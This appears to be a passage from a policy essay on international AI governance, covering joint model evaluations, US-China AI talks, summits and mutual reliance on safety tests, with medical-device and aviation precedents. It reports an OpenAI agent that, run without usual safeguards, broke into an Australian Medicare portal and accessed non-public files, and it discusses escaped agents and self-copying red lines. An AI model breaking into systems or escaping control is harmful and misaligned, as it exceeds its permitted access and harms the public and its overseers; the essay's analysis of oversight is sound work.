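The first full guidance document followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, wrote it for independent evaluators who test models for businesses and governments (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers how to choose a test, get the best performance from a model and keep records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It also explains how to make results comparable by controlling a model's settings and the scoring rules,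 the kinds of choices that led to different scores in the pilot.

The guidance covers automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that no person directly judges each answer in these evaluations, and a language model often does the scoring. They are a practical place to start because they are cheap to repeat. But in the network's own exercises, AI judges made many errors, especially outside English. Newer models may be better judges, and the network could check this in a fourth exercise. Members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents.

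### Whether better measurement settles anything important

Critics can accept all of this technical work and still object that it avoids the main disagreement. Governments mostly disagree about how much risk to accept and who should decide, which shared definitions and tests cannot settle. Even if China and the United States agreed on exactly how often a chatbot criticises the government, only China would treat that number as a reason to block it.

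The network's own discussions support the objection. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members and companies had not settled whether tests should use a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Without one, institutes can agree on a score and still not know whether it is cause for concern.

Governments can't tell what they disagree about until they have removed the accidental differences. In the pilot, a gap of more than six points on the mathematics test almost disappeared once the institutes compared their code. The gap on the reading test remained, and the institutes could then trace it to a choice about how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. Without that explanation, each side would have been more inclined to trust its own score, but with it, regulators can debate the choice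 openly.

The third exercise also exposed disagreements about values. Reviewers differed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. A European privacy regulator might well object to sharing the name, and a Chinese internet regulator would probably object to unblocking the website. Both questions are more precise than a general argument about rights or state control.

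The reply is convincing for governments that take part. It is much weaker for China, whose views on unblocking websites differ most from those of the members and whose experts were not there to explain them. An academic test, *EADC*, can fill a little of this gap. It covers both Chinese and EU law, and each question cites the rules behind it. Each model's overall score does not show which legal system the model failed to follow, but researchers could use the citations to calculate a separate score for each system.

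## Summits, bilateral talks and shared scientific assessments

China and most developing countries are outside the network of AI safety institutes. Their officials meet other governments mainly at summits, at the United Nations and in bilateral talks. These meetings rarely produce binding rules, but they can help officials better understand why another government acts as it does. This understanding is useful even to a government that doesn't plan to change its own rules, because it makes the other government's actions easier to predict.

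### What talking can change

A government can use a meeting to explain its own reasons. An American reading China's content standard in translation has to guess which dangers "safety" refers to, but a Chinese official can tell them.

Officials can also correct false beliefs about their own side. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was winning the race, according to Asia Times. American officials could answer that claim in person, though a denial alone would not be enough.

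The two sides can also agree on facts, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, even if they set different rules for releasing it.

Governments face no direct penalty for making false statements in talks. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk", and a listener can learn from them only if the speaker has some reason to be truthful. The American and Chinese governments both want to avoid an accidental war, so each has a reason to be honest about an accident, but much less reason to be honest about how capable its best model is.

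This matters most in an emergency. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that the United States or China could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose a cyberattack from servers in China hits American hospitals, and American officials think a deliberate attack and an escaped AI agent are equally likely. Beijing then tells them that an agent has escaped. If Beijing would send that warning in 90% of real accidents, but also in 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story, the warning raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If Beijing would send it in 90% of both, the probability stays at 50%, and the warning doesn't help American officials distinguish an accident from an attack.

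The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an emergency channel becomes more valuable once both sides have used it honestly for small incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly recommends that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking before they need to.

### Official and unofficial dialogues

Diplomats call official talks Track 1. The participants can commit their governments, so they mostly keep to positions agreed in advance. In Track 2 dialogues, academics, former officials and business people speak for themselves. They can explore ideas that ministers would avoid raising, but can't promise that anyone will act on them.

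Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The dialogue therefore continued through more than two years in which the two governments held no official AI talks. In another dialogue series, former officials and experts spent four days in Beijing in October 2025 discussing subjects such as semiconductors off the record, then published the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

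Track 1.5 dialogues bring together government officials and non-officials. Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, at one such dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known unofficial meetings on extreme risks. They bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

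These statements are good evidence that some senior Chinese scientists take loss of control seriously. They are weaker evidence about the Chinese government's views, because the organisers choose whom to invite and the scientists sign as individuals.

### Who belongs to each forum

| Forum | Members | Output | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Countries the host invites | Declarations, company pledges and a scientific report | None |
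| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU attending | Leaders' statements and the Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discussions and a summary by the chairs | None |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | A yearly report | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council members and other countries that join | A treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify it, once in force |
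| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join the body China proposed | Cooperation on development, standards and governance | Based on an agreement between governments; untested |

The Council of Europe is the forum with the greatest legal weight, but it includes few of the countries that disagree most. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate its AI convention. Schwab and colleagues point out that five were Latin American and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. China therefore had no part in the text. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by it. The convention also largely exempts national security and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies.

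The UN has the widest membership. In 2024 one of its advisory bodies examined seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in August 2025, and scheduled the first two Dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Panel can summarise evidence on civilian AI but cannot tell governments what to do, and no more than two of its members may share a nationality. Even so, the United States, which objects to global governance of AI in general, was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026.

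China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and the Chinese legislature ratified an agreement on it in November 2026. A plan the Chinese government released in July 2026 also offers other countries access to data, computing power and open-source AI, along with joint work on rules and security. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than reducing its risks. A forum that offers help with both benefits and risks will probably appeal to them more than one that only discusses catastrophe.

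### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

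Later hosts widened the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on development and access. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed its declaration, which relies on voluntary measures. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

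About 60 countries, including China and India, supported the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, for different reasons.

The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that the government wanted to avoid upsetting Washington, which the prime minister's office denied. The official reason is believable because ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same week, but both motives may have played a part.

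The United States gave no detailed official explanation for not signing. In a speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry, objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American companies, and said the discussion should focus on AI's opportunities instead of its safety. Britain wanted more about security in the text, while the American administration was wary of international rules in general. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* rightly warns against sorting countries into two camps by who signed.

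Other governments arguably learned more from the refusals than they would have from two more signatures. A country can sign a vague declaration for many reasons, but Vance's speech was an accurate guide to how the administration would treat global AI rules for at least the next 21 months.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

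A group of researchers drafts the report from published studies. An Expert Advisory Panel, other specialists, companies and civil society groups then comment on the drafts. For the first full edition, thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated panel members, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, and 96 experts contributed in all. The British AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, but the chair and writers decide what the report contains. The report assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

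Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report than over the main UN climate assessments, whose summaries they approve line by line. Its writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, can therefore work faster and don't have to soften findings that a government dislikes. But governments can also more easily ignore findings they never approved.

The report records most disagreement in its main text. On loss of control, the first full edition says that some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The interim version also had a section for differing views, where Ireland's nominee worried that its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Recording experts' disagreements is more useful for comparing governments than averaging their views would be, because an official can see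 whether another country's policy rests on a fringe belief or on one side of a real scientific dispute.

The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The report can still inform American officials, but it is no longer a set of facts that both the US and Chinese governments have endorsed.

### The 2024 talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the meeting as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated it as a specialised discussion of risk. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side protested against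 American technology restrictions.

China and the US later agreed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but did not hold it while Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi made more progress themselves in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement still allows either military to use AI to detect incoming missiles, and a president who acted on a false alarm from such a system would still be the human in control. It is much narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how people sometimes describe it. Neither side can check whether the other complies.

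### The 2026 dialogue and its two versions

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) expected the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. But when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, they mainly discussed trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence about AI, despite its headline.

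According to an analysis from Fudan University, using the trade negotiators would help because they already meet often, but they would probably steer the talks towards matters such as export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping export controls separate and starting with narrow technical risks, leaving red lines until the two sides trust each other more. The Brookings plan seems better for safety, since a negotiator who can trade a testing agreement for chips has a reason to withhold the agreement.

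The Washington summit on 23–25 September produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments published separate, slightly different lists of results. Their accounts of what their leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November differ more.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
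| Next meeting (September) | By November | In November |
| Human control (November) | Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | AI must always remain under human control |
| Military agreement (November) | A major achievement of the trip | Not mentioned |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese list, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. To most researchers, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, so a reader of the American text could think that the channel excludes accidents with ordinary chatbots. Trump said that the leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without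 going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The military agreement is known mainly from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that selects its own target during a battle might violate the first version but comply with the second.

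Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general call to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. This doesn't contradict Bessent, since one side's statement may leave out something the leaders agreed on. But an officer in either military could not learn from the report what the other side had promised. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

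The incident channel is just as vague. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly two days before the Shenzhen meeting who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If the Hugging Face break-in had hit a Chinese company instead, American officials could not have determined from the published terms whether to report it.

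### Whether understanding has improved

The number of meetings and signatures is poor evidence of understanding. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but did not join the ministerial statement at Seoul, while the United States signed at all of them except Paris. Neither country's view of AI risk is likely to have changed that often. Four other kinds of evidence would be more convincing:

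1. The governments publish matching accounts of what they agreed.
2. Officials can describe the other side's position in terms that the other side accepts.
3. They become better at predicting its next rule or its reaction to an incident. Each side could write down its predictions before a meeting and check them a year later.
4. An emergency channel has named staff, agreed triggers and a record of test messages.

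The Lima statement passes the first test because both governments published essentially the same commitment, but Shenzhen does not, at least on military AI. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to passing the second test because it presents competing views fairly, though they are the views of scientists rather than governments.

Nobody outside the governments can apply the third test, because officials don't publish such predictions. There is no public evidence that the incident channel meets the fourth, though it is only a few months old and the two governments may have arranged more in private. The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that contact has given each government more information about the other, but it doesn't show that either has become better at using that information.

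### Delay, publicity and spying

Some critics worry that dialogue gives governments an excuse not to act. Burnham prefers to have international principles before a British AI bill, which invites that suspicion. Similarly, a company that dislikes regulation can praise global talks because they are slow.

The usual reply is that governments can talk and legislate at the same time. California later turned the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks into a legal duty. This doesn't prove that the pledge led to the law, but it fits what a practitioner cited by Schwab and colleagues calls "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared expectations. Chatham House, a British think tank cited in the same paper, is more pessimistic. It expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if there are already institutions to build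 on. Even on that view, setting up forums now has some value.

Publicity is a second concern. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described Xi's Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Ceremony can still help, because officials often need their leaders' approval before they can speak frankly to a rival. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up. Naming a responsible office and publishing a threshold would address this criticism better than holding another summit.

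The third concern is that each side will use the talks to gather intelligence. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A detailed test for hacking ability could show a rival which skills to train, and an incident alert could reveal a weakness to exploit. Neither country trusts the other's motives. In the week of the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China, and Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous".

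Governments can reduce this risk by choosing what to share. Advice on keeping test agents away from the internet helps a rival prevent accidents but does little to make its models more capable. The results of a bioweapons test are far more sensitive, and governments can withhold them. Alerts can also leave out technical details. To stop American officials from mistaking an accident for an attack, Beijing would need to say that an agent had escaped and which systems it might reach, but not how the model worked. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that this kind of practical cooperation can coexist with competition. The argument will be more convincing once one government has warned the other about a problem it was embarrassed to disclose.

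## How shared understanding could make commercial deployment safer

If talks between governments make AI products safer, they probably do so through a chain of five steps:

1. Governments learn what each other's rules require.
2. They accept some of each other's evidence.
3. Companies stop repeating tests that several governments require.
4. Regulators spend the time they save on whatever differs in their own market.
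5. Warnings about incidents reach other governments sooner.

Joint tests by AI safety institutes offer some evidence for the first step, but there is very little evidence from AI for the other four. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from medical devices and aircraft, where regulators in different countries have relied on each other for years. The comparison is imperfect because an airliner changes much more slowly than a chatbot.

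### Four ways to cooperate

Suppose country A has tested a model that a company now wants to sell in country B.

| Arrangement | What country B does |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | Reads A's results but still runs all its own tests |
| Reliance | Uses A's results for part of its decision, and can ask for more or refuse |
| Mutual recognition | Treats A's tests or approval as meeting its own rules, and A does the same for B |
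| Identical rules | Applies the same requirements as A, but may still insist on its own tests |

Two countries can have identical rules and still not trust each other's laboratories. Mutual recognition doesn't require identical rules, only an agreement that both countries' rules protect people equally well. Officials nonetheless often talk about identical rules, trust in laboratories and mutual recognition as if each led naturally to the next.

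Australia's medical device regulator, the TGA, practises reliance, which means it assesses foreign audit reports "as part of the evidence" but makes its own decision. This seems the best approach for AI at present. Officials in Tokyo and Brussels could both use a measurement of how often an AI model helps hackers, even if they disagree about what rate is acceptable.

### Where the saved days go

A hypothetical company wants to sell an AI agent in five markets, each of which requires 200 staff-days of testing. Of these, 120 cover the same things everywhere, such as resistance to hacking, and 80 cover local matters, such as language and privacy law. Testing separately for each market takes 5 × 200 = 1,000 staff-days. If the company does the common part once and all five regulators accept it, the total is 120 + (5 × 80) = 520 staff-days.

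The company has saved 480 staff-days, but the agent is no safer. With ten testers, the company could finish in 52 working days instead of 100 and launch almost ten weeks earlier. However, it would no longer repeat the common tests four times, and those repeats may have been useful.

The value of repeating common tests depends on how much the rounds differ. If one round has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, five fully independent rounds would all miss it only about 1% of the time (a 40% chance of missing it each time, or 0.4<sup>5</sup>). But if all five used the same questions and scoring software, they would tend to miss the same flaw, and the last four would add almost nothing.

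A better use of the savings is to pay a second team to repeat the common part with different methods. That brings the total to 640 days, which still saves 360. If the second team is independent, the chance of missing the flaw falls from 40% to 16%. A company with competitors close behind has little reason to do this voluntarily, so regulators would have to make it a condition of accepting shared tests.

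### One audit for several medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) works much like the shared tests in the example. An independent auditing firm visits a manufacturer once and checks it against an international quality standard, plus the extra requirements of each country where it sells. According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, this one audit can satisfy the relevant requirements of all five participating regulators (Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States). The regulators watch each auditing firm carry out three audits before fully recognising it. The program examines how a manufacturer controls quality and does not approve the devices themselves.

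Medical device regulators found it difficult to accept the same evidence. In a 2014–2016 pilot of a shared audit program, four regulators reviewed the same 61 audit reports, but all four could use only 36 of them (59%). FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) gives a target of more than 80%, which three of the four met individually. The regulators also planned to measure how consistently they reached the same conclusions, but dropped that target because each judged the reports by different criteria. AI regulators should expect the same problem. The device regulators addressed it with a more specific report template, extra audit instructions and follow-up questions to the auditors.

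Few manufacturers joined at first, and by the end of 2016 the program had 161 sites, less than half the target. Canada then replaced its own audit scheme with MDSAP, and by early 2026 the total had passed 7,300 (Ishibashi 2026, *Using MDSAP in reliance*). Companies apparently join in large numbers once an important market effectively requires it.

The program seems to reduce repetition. Ishibashi, of Japan's medical device regulator, presented a 2024 survey in which 85% of organisations had cut their on-site audits. Only 67.5% saw a cost benefit, so for some organisations that cut audits, the single audit probably cost about as much as the visits it replaced.

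The evidence that regulators then concentrate on what differs is weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take participating sites off its list for routine inspections. South Korea, an affiliate of the program, lets manufacturers combine its own audit with the MDSAP one. A Korean official at the same workshop as Ishibashi said that auditors check the common requirements together and spend extra days on the Korean ones. Korea can also waive its on-site inspection after reading an MDSAP report, unless the report contains one problem of the most serious grade or two of the next grade down.

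Drug factory inspections are a less encouraging example. The industry group EFPIA surveyed its members about inspections in 2025 and found that foreign authorities either relied on another regulator or did their own inspections, generally without reducing the time or scope. Regulators may find it easier to skip an inspection than to shorten one.

None of these figures measures whether patients are safer. To find out, a researcher would have to compare recalls or patient injuries involving products from participating and non-participating manufacturers, and allow for the possibility that careful companies were more likely to join.

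### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about reliance

In aviation, the country that designs an aircraft certifies it, and other countries usually validate that decision with much less work. Certifying the Airbus A220 from scratch took about 160,000 person-hours, according to a Canadian House of Commons committee report. Transport Canada spent about 15,000 hours on its independent validation of the Boeing 737 MAX, World of Aviation reports. These are different aircraft, but the gap explains why countries rely on each other's certifications.

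Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators blamed MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to an international review described in Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS.

Poor information at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left Canada's regulator poorly informed too. Transport Canada asked about MCAS in 2016, but a breakdown in communication between Boeing and the FAA affected what it learned. An engineer told the committee that a foreign regulator looking for a risk nobody had flagged would be searching for "a needle in a haystack".

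Canadian test pilots raised other concerns, about the aircraft's behaviour near a stall and its automatic flight controls. Transport Canada approved the aircraft in June 2017, before either question was resolved, to avoid delaying deliveries. Officials said that such questions are common and do not necessarily point to a serious danger, so answers might not have prevented the crashes. Still, a regulator can safely rely on another's review only if it is willing to wait for answers to its own questions. The Canadian House of Commons committee recommended that Transport Canada withhold approval until it has resolved all significant concerns.

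Brazil's regulator, ANAC, learned more from its own evaluation. In January 2018, nine months before the first crash, it identified differences between the aircraft and earlier 737s and required airlines to train pilots on MCAS before flying it in Brazil. Brazilian pilots therefore learned about a system that Boeing had not explained to many others, although the software itself was not fixed. In the invented example, Brazil corresponds to the one market that spends another 120 days repeating the common tests.

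A regulator can receive a foreign safety warning quickly and still not examine it closely enough. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody changed MCAS or took other action. Transport Canada received the findings, and it made pilots memorise more of the emergency procedure than the FAA required, but it did not ask for the detailed analysis until after the second crash.

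The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for approving changes to an older design, but that the procedure did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes. AI developers also update models in small steps. If each update is too small to trigger a new test, a foreign approval could soon describe a model that no longer exists, so any agreement to rely on foreign approvals should state which changes cancel them.

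### Whether European rules delay releases

Companies often want cooperation because they hope to launch sooner, and they complain most about Europe. *Navigating Europe's AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, asserts that several big technology companies held back features there because they were unsure how to comply. This is a claim about the companies' motives, and the commentary gives no count of delayed products to support it.

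The best-known delays had different causes. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. Apple held back several AI features that year, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Only the Italian case involved a legal order, and none involved the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

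Shared testing would not have helped with any of these delays, since none came from repeating the same test in several countries. Some delays are also useful. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, for example, OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

Better evidence would include each product's launch date in every market, the law the company blamed for any delay, whether a regulator had ordered anything, and what the company changed before launching. If a product was equally late in countries without that law, something else probably caused the delay.

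### Whether EU rules change AI models elsewhere

Reliance would matter less if companies already followed the EU's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders the Brussels Effect. It can happen because companies find it cheaper to make one product for all markets than separate versions, or because other governments copy the rules. While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both effects for parts of it.

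Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* points to Peru's laws and to drafts in Canada and Brazil, but the Canadian bill has since stalled. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad better fits "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different routes to similar goals and learn from the results.

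Whether companies apply the rules worldwide is more disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) thinks developers can keep one model and vary only the paperwork, while Iradukunda (2025) thinks the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself and so spread with it.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, which the EU may eventually require developers to change, and says EU requirements could influence these models if the requirements are specific early enough. Iradukunda's argument covers only the Code's signatories. Their remaining disagreement is largely a technical question about where a developer puts its safeguards. A model trained to refuse requests for help with weapons will refuse them wherever it is deployed, but a developer that blocks those requests with a separate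 filter can easily switch the filter off outside Europe.

The available evidence doesn't settle this. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot providers still use the vocabulary of the EU's privacy law, but only the French company Mistral mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This slightly supports Christoph's position, but privacy policies are an unlikely place to find safeguards against weapons. CSET forecasts that the Code's safety chapter may shape expectations worldwide. A more direct test would be to send the same dangerous requests to the same model from Paris and Nairobi and compare the refusals.

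Governments can rely more on each other's tests when the model and its safeguards are the same in each country. Kenyan officials, for example, can learn a lot from a European test if the same system is used in Nairobi, but the result would mislead them if a filter that was on during the test is off there.

### The Medicare breach: a warning that came too late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally without the usual safeguards. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

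Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges emails and text messages released in parliament into a timeline that shows how the three months were spent.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 |
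| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 9 |

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It adds that the breach may have affected three other government systems.

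The complaint is fair, but a reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If a rule like California's, which sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery, had covered this incident, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident, and better monitoring inside the company could have saved much more time.

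The last nine days of delay arose mostly in Australia. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the news reached the prime minister's office four days after that. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the international network of such institutes, but it did not get an earlier warning through its membership. A list of named contacts, agreed in advance with developers and other governments, would be an easy improvement.

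Medical device regulators have gone further. MDSAP auditors send urgent findings to the regulators in "5-day notices", after which Brazil can suspend a product or send its own inspectors. Regulators also share a set of codes for describing device failures, so that a report from Singapore means the same thing in Ireland. But even after years of cooperation, they still differ on which events a company must report and how soon.

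### What agreement could make worse

When governments have to agree on a shared test, the one that wants the least testing has a lot of bargaining power. In the invented example, it might agree to only 60 common days instead of 120. This does little harm if the other four can require the missing 60 days themselves, just as MDSAP lets countries add their own requirements. The harm is greater if a trade agreement bans additional tests, because no country can then require more than the weakest standard.

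Shared blind spots are harder to notice because agreement looks like confirmation. If ten institutes use the same AI judge and it misreads answers in Telugu, they will all report the same wrong score. Some deliberate duplication is therefore worth funding, especially on dangers such as loss of control, where a single missed flaw could do great harm.

The most likely failure is probably treating different things as equivalent. Officials can mistake similar wording for similar requirements, or accept a genuine test result that belongs to a different product, such as an older version of the model or one with a different filter. A test report meant for use abroad should therefore state the exact version, settings, languages and safeguards tested.

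Sharing also creates more places where secrets can leak. If each of five governments had a 5% chance of leaking a set of test questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%. Developers could then train their models on the leaked questions, and high scores would mean little. Governments can reduce this risk by sharing methods and results widely but keeping the questions at one or two institutes.

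Incident warnings need similar care. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained in general terms how to make a government server carry out instructions. This would have helped an attacker until staff repaired the server. The agency that runs the damaged system needs those details immediately, but other governments usually need only a less technical warning at first.
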